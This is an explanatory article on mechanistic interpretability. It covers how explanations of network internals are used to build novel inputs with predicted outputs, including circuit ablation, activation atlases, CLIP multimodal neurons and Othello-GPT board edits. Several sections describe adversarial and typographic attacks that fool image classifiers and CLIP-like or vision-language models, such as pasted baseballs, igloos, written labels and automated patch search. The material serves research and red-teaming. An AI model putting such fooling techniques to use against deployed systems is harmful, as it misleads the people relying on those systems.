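# Using mechanistic understanding to construct novel inputs with predicted behavior

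## What does it mean to predict a model's behavior on an input no one has tried?

A mechanistic explanation describes how a neural network's internal parts interact to produce its behavior. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that develops such explanations. The people who train a network choose its architecture, its data and the procedure that adjusts its weights (the numbers that govern every calculation), but they do not write the calculations themselves, so researchers have to take measurements inside the finished network to learn how it works.

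An explanation that rests on such measurements may be wrong or incomplete, and researchers can test it by using it to make a prediction. They design an input that nobody has given the network, state what the network will do with it, and then run the network on it. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, networks that play board games, and language models. A correct prediction is evidence that the explanation holds beyond the examples it came from, but the strength of that evidence depends a lot on the details of the test.

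### The parts of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which contains many units called neurons. For each input, a neuron produces a number called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the list of numbers, or vector, that a whole layer or another part of the network produces.

A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of stripes, that the network represents with a neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a feature: its activation must predict whether the property is present, and changing it must change the network's behavior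 in the matching way. A neuron that responds to every tiger photograph but has no influence on the output meets only the first condition.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and takes the most information from those with the largest weights.

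A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who identified it, carries out one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied example in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper examines how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The circuit it describes contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, called name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

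A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about tense, but later layers may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany tense. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorize. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for other methods to test.

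### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by interfering with it while the network runs. Ablation removes whatever the part contributes. The crudest version sets the part's activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts rely on the average activation as a baseline. They instead replaced the activation with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain position but removes the information about which name occurred twice.

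Patching replaces the activation of one part of a network with the activation that part produced on a different input. If inserting a head's activation from a sentence about Alice and Tom changes the network's answer on a sentence about Mary and John, the head carries information that the answer depends on. Path patching refines this method by replacing the activation only along chosen connections, which shows where the information goes.

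In both methods the effect of a part is a subtraction:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the part's activation replaced)

M is any measure of the behavior. For the name task, it is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 in favor of the right name. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Suppose ablating one head cut the gap to 0.56, a number invented for illustration. The head's effect would be 3, and "Mary" would be less than twice as likely as "John".

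Researchers test whether a behavior collapses without a circuit and whether the circuit can produce the behavior by itself. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces what the whole network does. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior. Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable, because networks contain redundant components. In GPT-2 small, for example, certain "backup" heads take over the copying only when the name mover heads are disabled.

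### Why researchers asked for forecasts

Researchers usually run ablation and patching on the same kind of input that produced the explanation. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a review of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) objected that interpretability researchers too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They argued that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data it has been tested on, and that extending it further is risky. They also ranked the ways of judging an interpretability tool. The weakest is to look at a picture of what excites a neuron and say that it looks like an X. It is somewhat better to test a prediction, for instance that the neuron responds more reliably to inputs with X than to inputs without it. They most wanted evidence that a tool helps people do something useful, such as design a new input that fools the network or find a fault (a trojan)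 that somebody has planted in it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticized much of the field for assuming that people know a good explanation when they see it. Two of the experiments they proposed score a person's understanding of a model. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one, which comes close to designing an input from an explanation. Their motivation was partly safety, because nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, again called for more rigor in interpretability research.

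Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most recent restatement in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where they argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In machine learning, they note, "prediction" usually means a model's output, whereas a scientific prediction is a researcher's statement about what will happen under specified conditions, and its success or failure counts for or against the researcher's understanding. They suggest using a model's internals to assemble sets of inputs on which it is likely to fail. They also graded four families of methods against their three standards, and none met all of them. The grades are the researchers' judgments, not experimental results, but they come from people who want the program to succeed.

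*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants judge, partly from a model's internals, whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In a trial on one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 57.5 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A classifier built on the model's internal confidence signals was right 69 percent of the time.

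### The test in five steps

A constructed input is one that a researcher designs from a mechanistic explanation and gives to the unmodified network.

1. Derive an explanation from the network's internals on some set of inputs.
2. Deduce what the explanation implies for an input that nobody has tried.
3. Build that input.
4. Run the unmodified network on it.
5. Run a control input as well, one changed in a similar way but without the property that matters according to the explanation, and compare the results.

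An invented example shows the steps at work. Suppose that researchers study an image classifier on photographs of animals. They find a feature for orange and a feature for stripes, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and a later neuron that combines them:

tiger score = 1.5 × orange + 1.5 × stripes − 2

The network outputs "tiger" when the score is above zero. A tiger scores 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. A fox is orange but has no stripes, and a zebra has stripes but isn't orange, so each scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula uses only orange color and stripes, so the researchers deduce that an orange road barrier with stripes will also score 1 and be labeled "tiger", while a plain orange barrier and a striped gray one will each score −0.5 and won't get that label. They then photograph all three barriers and run the network on the photos.

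The test is useful because the explanation could fit every animal photograph and still be wrong. Suppose the network also has a fur feature that the researchers missed, and the true formula is 1.5 × orange + 1.5 × stripes + 1.5 × fur − 3.5. All the animals in the photographs have fur, so the fur term always adds 1.5, and the formula reduces to the one the researchers wrote down. If they ablate orange or stripes on those photographs, the two formulas give exactly the same result, but they give different results on the barriers, which have no fur.

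| Input | Orange | Stripes | Fur | Score without fur term | Score with fur term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fox | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zebra | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Orange striped barrier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Plain orange barrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Gray striped barrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in machine translation. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, a neuron that triggers the masculine article in Spanish might represent either "doctor" or "male", and only sentences where one occurs without the other can show which. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, recommends a general method of changing the data so that the supposed mechanism stays intact while competing shortcuts fail. The striped barrier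 does this by keeping the orange and the stripes but removing the fur. Even a correct forecast would not rule out every other explanation. The network might also need an outdoor background, for example, and the test would not reveal this if all the barriers stood on a road.

### Constructed inputs, activation edits and blind search

Two other procedures look much like this test and support different conclusions.

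An activation edit changes the network's internal state while the input stays the same. Examples include ablation, patching, and experiments in which researchers altered the board position represented inside a network trained on the game Othello. In the tiger example, a researcher could run the network on the photograph of the fox and set the stripes activation to 1, which would raise the score from −0.5 to 1 and change the answer to "tiger". This would show that the stripes feature influences the answer, but not that painted stripes on a barrier would activate the feature, which might respond only to the curved stripes on an animal's flank. The edit may also produce a combination of activations that no real input would, a problem that Barez and colleagues note for one family of patching methods.

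A pattern inside a network can also predict its behavior on new inputs even when edits show that the pattern doesn't cause that behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on synthetic tasks for which several rules fit the training data perfectly. They could use a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when they ablated the parts of the network that produced those patterns, they found that the patterns sometimes worked against the rule they predicted.

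An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer. The usual way to find one is blind optimization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, in whatever direction raises the score for the wrong label. The striped barrier is also an adversarial example, since "tiger" is the wrong answer, but it was designed using knowledge of the orange and stripes features. The pixel search doesn't use that knowledge, so its success is no evidence about those features.

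In feature synthesis, a program generates an input from scratch to produce a chosen activation or output. Researchers often use it to discover what a neuron responds to. Used this way, it supplies an explanation that still needs a separate test. Räuker and colleagues point out that interpretability tools can help design adversarial examples, which can in turn reveal the features a network relies on.

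### Five questions for every case

An off-distribution input is one unlike earlier data, which can mean the network's training data or only the data researchers used to develop the explanation. For example, road barriers might be common in the classifier's training set but absent from the animal photographs the researchers studied. Predicting the classifier's behavior on road barriers would then test how far the explanation extends, but would show little about how the network handles inputs unlike its training data.

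A prediction is stronger when it is more specific. Predicting that the network will misclassify the barrier is a weak claim, because a classifier can go wrong in many ways. Predicting that it will answer "tiger" is stronger. The formula allows an even more specific prediction. With full stripes, the score crosses zero when the orange activation is one third, so a barrier that fades gradually from orange to gray should lose the "tiger" label at that point.

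A prediction is more convincing if researchers made it before seeing the result, because a network has so many parts that it is easy to find one that seems to explain an odd result afterward. Readers also have reason for caution when researchers picked a prediction for publication from a larger number of attempts. Räuker and colleagues call such cherry-picking pervasive and ask for results on randomly chosen tasks, including failures.

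If the model also classifies the control, a plain orange barrier, as a tiger, then the stripes did not cause the result and the prediction came true for the wrong reason. A control that differs from the constructed input in several ways at once is little better than none, because any of those differences could explain a change in the output.

A test of the explanation should check whether a search without it would have found the input. Somebody might have found the barrier by running a few thousand photographs of street furniture through the model, or by guessing that orange stripes would cause trouble. Barez and colleagues include this comparison in their proposed measure of an explanation's usefulness, which is how often people predict the model's behavior correctly with the explanation minus how often they do so without it. Simple alternatives can be hard to beat, as in an experiment by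 Judy Borowski and others, cited by Räuker and colleagues, in which ordinary photographs that strongly excited a neuron helped people predict its responses better than synthesized images did. A fair comparison must also give the alternative method the same time and number of tries.

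## Can features found inside an image classifier be turned into pictures that fool it?

The orange barrier with stripes was imaginary, but researchers have made many real pictures the same way. They look inside a classifier for a feature that supports one label and that an unrelated object also activates, then paste that object into a photograph. At first, a person studied the features and worked out what would fool the network. Later, programs did most of the searching and people described the results. A picture that a program finds still needs a separate test, in which someone explains why it works and uses the explanation to build another.

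### Baseballs and noodles

In 2019 a team from Google and OpenAI made such pictures for InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, first drew a map of what a layer of the network represents:

1. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the layer's activation vector for one randomly chosen patch of each image.
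2. A standard program laid the vectors out on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each cell, they used feature synthesis to generate a small picture, or icon, that produces roughly those average activations.
5. They estimated how much each cell's activations raise or lower the score of every class.

The estimate in the last step is an attribution, which is a sum over neurons:

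attribution to a class = h₁g₁ + h₂g₂ + h₃g₃ + …

Here h₁ is the activation of the first neuron, and g₁ is the rate at which the class's score rises as that activation increases. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the score for "great white shark", it contributes 1 to the sum. The sum gives the neurons' contribution to the score exactly in the last layer before the output, where the score depends linearly on the activations, but only approximately in earlier layers.

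The team arranged the icons by the difference between their attributions to two similar classes, to see how the network separates them. When they compared great white sharks with grey whales, one icon on the shark side also raised the scores of various balls, most of all "baseball". The researchers concluded that a single detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

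Another icon, round, shiny and metallic, separated scuba divers from snorkelers, although its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. Noodles separated woks from frying pans, but the team suspected this was because the training set contained more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. According to OpenAI's announcement of the atlases, adding noodles to the corner of a frying-pan photograph fooled the network 45 percent of the time, while some patches that exploited a detector that responded to two different things fooled it up to 93 percent of the time.

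Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. About two in five photographs switched to the predicted label, and about half did when the researchers could choose the most effective corner and size. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the baseball wasn't just covering up the whale. That control is useful but loose, because a baseball differs from noise in shape, color and almost everything else. A plain white ball would have better tested whether the stitching mattered.

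In all these cases, a person first interpreted an icon, and that interpretation correctly predicted the network's label. The noodle patch was also less effective than the baseball patch, which fits the noodle icons' position near the middle of the wok comparison, where the difference in attribution is small. But the researchers pointed out this connection only after seeing the result. They also acknowledged that many comparisons reveal no usable patch, that they had tested only one network, and that patches made by optimization work far more reliably. Still, the atlas showed them that such patches existed before they knew to look for any.

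### Neurons described in logic

An icon needs a person to interpret it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had a program describe neurons in words instead. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that in this case classified scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had marked which pixels show water, houses and some 1,100 other concepts. For each neuron, the program searched for the combination of concepts that best matched the places where the neuron was most active, using this score:

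IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the description is true) ÷ (pixels where at least one of these holds)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and a perfect match scores 1. The program started from single concepts, extended them with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten best formulas after each round. For neuron 106, the best single concept, "bullring", scored 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average score over all the neurons rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of ten, which still leaves most of what the neurons do undescribed.

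The connection weights from this layer to the output show which classes each neuron supports. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons that supported a class but had something irrelevant to it in their formula, and edited photographs by hand. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's classification from "corridor" to "clean room". The error didn't carry over to other networks trained on the same photographs, so it seems to be specific to this one.

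Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When the researchers turned the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", as it did in many of the other networks they tried. They took this as a sign that the networks had picked up a bias in the training photographs. The formula explains why "swimming hole" lost support but not why "grotto" replaced it, so the prediction is weaker than the one about the igloo.

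The researchers got similar results with a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons treats the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Given a sentence saying that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen, the model correctly accepted "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly found a contradiction.

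Mu and Andreas presented these pictures and sentences as examples and gave no overall success rate, but they did vary the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, while a picture designed to change "street" to "fire escape" worked less reliably. In each case the program generated the formula, and a person chose which part to exploit and predicted what the network would do.

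They also warned against treating a formula as proof that a neuron causes a decision. The igloo picture is only partial evidence of causation. It shows that igloos push the network toward "clean room", but the effect might also come through other neurons. To check, a researcher could ablate the neuron and see whether the answer goes back to "corridor".

### Written words and piggy banks

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a network that turns both images and text into vectors in a shared space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of candidate labels and picks the closest, so a user can change the labels without retraining the network. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. OpenAI's summary describes a neuron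 that is active for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

The researchers found such neurons by generating images that excite them and finding the dataset images that excite them most. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". They reasoned that dollar signs would activate it in any picture, and they got CLIP to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it. This label is predictable from what the neuron responds to, but a person who knew only that CLIP responds to text would have had less reason to expect it, because dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank".

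Written words can also fool CLIP. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes the researchers on a Granny Smith apple that CLIP classified as an iPod after they stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. It is less clear how much internal evidence contributed to this attack. According to the credits of the paper by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed attacks with written words once the team had found that it used text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked and found examples in real photographs. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have had the same idea without examining the network's internals. A person's reasoning predicted the label in both cases, but the iPod picture is weaker evidence for the value of studying neurons.

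Written-word attacks also worked on models that came after the first version of CLIP. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested them with *SCAM*, a collection of photographs of real objects with misleading words attached. It includes a version of the photographs with the words removed and another with words added digitally, so comparing the versions isolates the effect of the text. Misleading words significantly shifted the answers of CLIP-like models. Larger models that answer questions about images were also susceptible, despite their more advanced designs. The digital words were as effective as the real ones, so other researchers can easily run the test on a large scale. The study first appeared in April 2025, so it doesn't show how well the attacks work on the leading models of late 2026.

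Some versions of CLIP are transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens. *Dyslexify* (2026) traces the effect of written words in these models to a set of attention heads in the second half of the layers, which pass information about the text to the vector that summarizes the image. Ablating those heads, an edit to the model's activations, improved performance by up to 22 percent on images with misleading text. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), reported a gain of up to 19.6 percent, with a loss of less than 1 percent in ordinary accuracy.

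### Programs that search for the picture

Hand-made pictures are slow to produce, and the published ones may be the best of many attempts. In 2021 Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau and Gabriel Kreiman introduced a method called robust feature-level adversaries, which has an optimizer look for the misleading feature. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, describe how it works:

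1. Take an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and have it produce a patch.
2. Insert the patch into photographs of the source class, with random changes to its appearance and position.
3. Measure how strongly the classifier favors the target class.
4. Adjust the generator's internal activations to increase that score, and repeat.

Because the optimizer adjusts the generator instead of individual pixels, the patches tend to contain textures and shapes that a person can recognize. The person then describes what a patch looks like and pastes in a picture of a real object that fits the description. Only this last step tests a human prediction. It helps to show whether the synthetic patch works because of the object the person sees in it or because of some pattern the person doesn't notice. In the 2021 work, the test succeeded for three pairs of source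 and target classes. It failed for a fourth, in which natural patches were supposed to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies.

Casper and colleagues then automated the search for real objects too. They called the method SNAFUE, for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", where an embedding is the activation vector an image produces in a late layer. They tested it on an ImageNet classifier:

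1. Make ten synthetic patches with the optimizer.
2. Run those patches and 265,457 small natural images through the classifier, and record their embeddings.
3. Give more weight to the synthetic patches that fooled the classifier best, and to the neurons that responded consistently to all ten.
4. Select the 300 natural images with embeddings most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers.
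5. Paste the 300 images into 50 photographs of the source class and keep the ten that raise the target's score most.

The filter in step 4 is meant to stop the program from pasting in a picture of the target, but it can fail. When the program searched for patches that would make the classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, it returned pictures of African elephants.

Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE on the class pairs from all nine successful copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three of them from the activation atlases. It found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs, and in most cases the patches resembled those that people had found by hand. The test used a ResNet-18, while the atlases used InceptionV1, so weaknesses of this kind aren't confined to one network.

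They then ran the search on a much larger scale. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they used as targets the five classes that the network most often confused with it. They also tried ten kinds of clothing as sources with ten traffic-related objects as targets, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian's clothing for a street sign is dangerous. A patch's success rate was the share of patched photographs that received the target label, minus the share that received it without the patch.

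| | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of source and target class | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches tested | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which a patch fooled the network at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

These results are for the ten best of 300 candidates, so a typical candidate would do worse. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target class, with the same amount of screening, and these succeeded 10.4 percent of the time. The 6.9 percent for SNAFUE patches looks better in comparison than it does alone, because even pieces of the target itself worked only somewhat more often.

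The clothing results show a limit of natural patches. Between unrelated classes, they almost never fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, while the optimizer's synthetic patches usually did. Either the search missed suitable objects, or much of what drives the network's errors between unrelated classes doesn't correspond to any object people could paste in.

With SNAFUE, an optimizer and a similarity search produce the picture, and a person describes it afterwards. Some sets of patches are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other sets are ambiguous. The patches that changed one breed of brown dog to another contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered.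 A description such as "black and white birds look like killer whales to this network" becomes a prediction once somebody tests it on new photographs of such birds. However, the team mainly used SNAFUE to look for faults they had planted in a network themselves.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, also automated the reading of features. A neuron's second-order effect is the part of its influence that passes through later attention heads to the output. Because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, a program can approximate this effect as a combination of a few text vectors from a pool of descriptions such as "dog", "yellow" and "snowy". The resulting list describes the neuron and often contains unrelated ideas. To construct a misleading image, the program picks neurons that push CLIP toward the wrong label, takes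 unrelated ideas from their descriptions, and has an image generator draw a scene that contains them. If a neuron that supports "cat" also had the description "yellow", the program might have the generator draw a dog in a yellow room. As with the baseball, the prediction comes from a description of the features, but here a program wrote it. Unlike the 2021 method, this one doesn't adjust the picture step by step to raise the score for the wrong label.

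### Changes too small to see

All the pictures so far contain something a person can point to, such as a baseball, an igloo or a word. The best-known adversarial examples instead differ from ordinary photographs by pixel changes too small to notice, and nobody predicted them by examining features.

Small pixel changes that fool CLIP are easy to find. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, the usual pixel search typically needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP give a chosen wrong label a probability above 90 percent. Fort's *Pixels still beat text* compared this method with written words. A sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog made CLIP answer "bird", and a small change to the pixels then made it answer "frog". Adding the same word to a picture of a real bird helped CLIP reach the correct answer but gave no extra protection against pixel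 changes. If the goal is only to fool the network, pixel optimization works better than any of the hand-made pictures. Its success also shows how much of the network's behavior the feature descriptions had missed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that these changes have a mechanism too. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions in activation space that partly overlap. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is harmless on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, and networks can learn to suppress small activations. But an attacker can make many small amounts of interference add up:

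false activation of the target = δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

Each δ is how much the attacker activates one interfering feature, and each ε is that feature's overlap with the target. In an invented example, suppose that 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target and that activations below 0.3 have no effect on the network. Raising one of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, which is far below the threshold. Raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5, and the network responds as if the target were present. The attacker can repeat this at every layer, so the errors accumulate.

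Gorton and Lewis's case has four parts, and the first is theoretical. Superposition would explain why the changes look like random noise, since the interfering features share only their overlap with the target. It would also explain why protecting a network tends to reduce its accuracy, because a network with less superposition can store fewer features. But researchers already knew these facts, and other theories explain some of them. A 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and others, whose title Gorton and Lewis echo, proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but are easy to disturb. Its main evidence was that a network still performs well on normal images after training on adversarial images, each labeled with the wrong class it was altered to produce. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this result too, so the experiment doesn't settle which theory is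 right.

For the second part, the researchers used toy models, small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They can control the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occur together. They trained 30 models and found that those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

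In the third part, Gorton and Lewis reversed the experiment. They trained toy models on adversarial inputs to make them more robust, and superposition fell. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But some robust models resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

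The fourth part concerns a real classifier, ResNet-18, where nobody can measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. They reasoned that superposition makes this harder. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't reduce superposition in a real network and check whether it becomes harder to fool. Their results are therefore consistent with superposition being one of several causes of a network's vulnerability to being fooled.

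They also checked whether adversarial images activate more features than ordinary ones, as they should if attacks work by activating many interfering features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while images from a strong attack with many steps activated 351. Images from a simpler one-step attack activated only 128 in that stage, but they did activate more features than ordinary images in the earlier stages.

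If the theory is right, a researcher who knew a network's features and their overlaps could calculate in advance which tiny change would produce which wrong answer. Nelson Elhage and others, who proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, did this for a toy model, calculating the best attack on each output feature directly from the model's weights. Researchers don't have a complete list of the features in a real classifier or their overlaps, and they still rely on pixel optimization to find the change.

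## What do the edited Othello boards show about positions the model never saw?

Researchers can completely describe a position in a board game, unlike the features of an image classifier, and a short program can work out the legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this advantage to study a small transformer they had trained on lists of Othello moves, and found a representation of the board in its activations. When they altered that representation to show a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even if no legal game could have produced it.

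### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the center. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. A player with no legal move has to pass. Because a disc can change color many times, a list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show who owns them.

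The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the center, and it learned to predict the next token in a game. Its training included neither the rules nor the information that the tokens stand for squares on a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the top prediction of the random-games model was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was 5.17 percent for the championship model and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

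The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A two-layer probe got 1.7 percent of the squares wrong when reading the seventh layer of the random-games model, compared with about 26 percent for a network with random weights. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

### Changing one square

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it:

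1. Run the model on a partial game and use the probe to read the board, B, from the activations.
2. Pick one square and define a target board, B′, that differs from B only there.
3. At the fourth layer, take the activation vector for the latest move and adjust it until the probe reads B′.
4. Let the next layer run on the edited vector, then edit that layer's output in the same way. Repeat this up to the last layer.
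5. Take the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and compare them with those moves.

The adjustment in step 3 uses gradient descent, which makes small changes in whatever direction reduces an error:

x′ = x − α × (rate at which L changes with x)

Here x is the activation vector, x′ is the edited version, α is the size of the change, and L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation but changes the probe and keeps the activations fixed.

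Suppose it is black's turn and one row has a black disc on C3, white discs on D3 and E3, and nothing on F3. Black can play F3 because this traps both white discs. If an edit turns E3 black, a disc on F3 no longer traps anything in that row, so the model should stop predicting F3 unless the move is legal along another line.

Editing the activations at one layer isn't enough, because attention heads keep bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations are unchanged. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer right after the first edit turned the disc back to its old color, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Editing only the deepest layers didn't work well either, because the probe read the new board but the model had too few layers left to work out new moves from it.

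The test set had 2,000 cases, each made up of a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. Legal play could have reached the edited board in only half of the cases. For each case, the researchers counted as errors the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without an edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same boards.

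Every wrong prediction takes the place of a right one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 amounts to one wrong move in about 17 cases. The unedited scores are also needed for comparison, because changing one square altered the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, and most of the old predictions would still have been right. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses a score that also accounts for probabilities. It runs from −1, if the model's probability stays on the moves legal on the original board, to +1, if all of it shifts to the moves legal on the edited board.

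Li and colleagues also used the edits to see which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the random-games model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, breaking one made little difference, as expected from the rules of Othello, which require only one.

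### A board that no game can reach

No Othello game can leave a single disc alone in a corner, because each new disc has to go next to one already on the board. Othello-GPT takes a list of moves as input, so no legal input leads to this position. A researcher could enter an illegal list, but the rules wouldn't define the resulting board, and there would be no right answer to compare with the model's predictions. Researchers can present the position only by writing it into the activations, which makes this an activation edit rather than a constructed input.

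If Li and colleagues are right, the earlier layers work out the board from the moves, and the later layers work out the legal moves from the board. The edit replaces the board that the earlier layers produced, so it tests only the later layers. The low error on unreachable boards is good evidence that the later layers can handle combinations of discs that were in none of the training games, but it is not evidence about how the earlier layers would handle an unfamiliar list of moves.

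Another experiment in the same paper did use unfamiliar lists of moves. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained a new model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, excluding a quarter of all possible games. On sequences it had never seen, the model erred on 0.02 percent of moves, compared with 0.01 percent for the model trained on all four openings.

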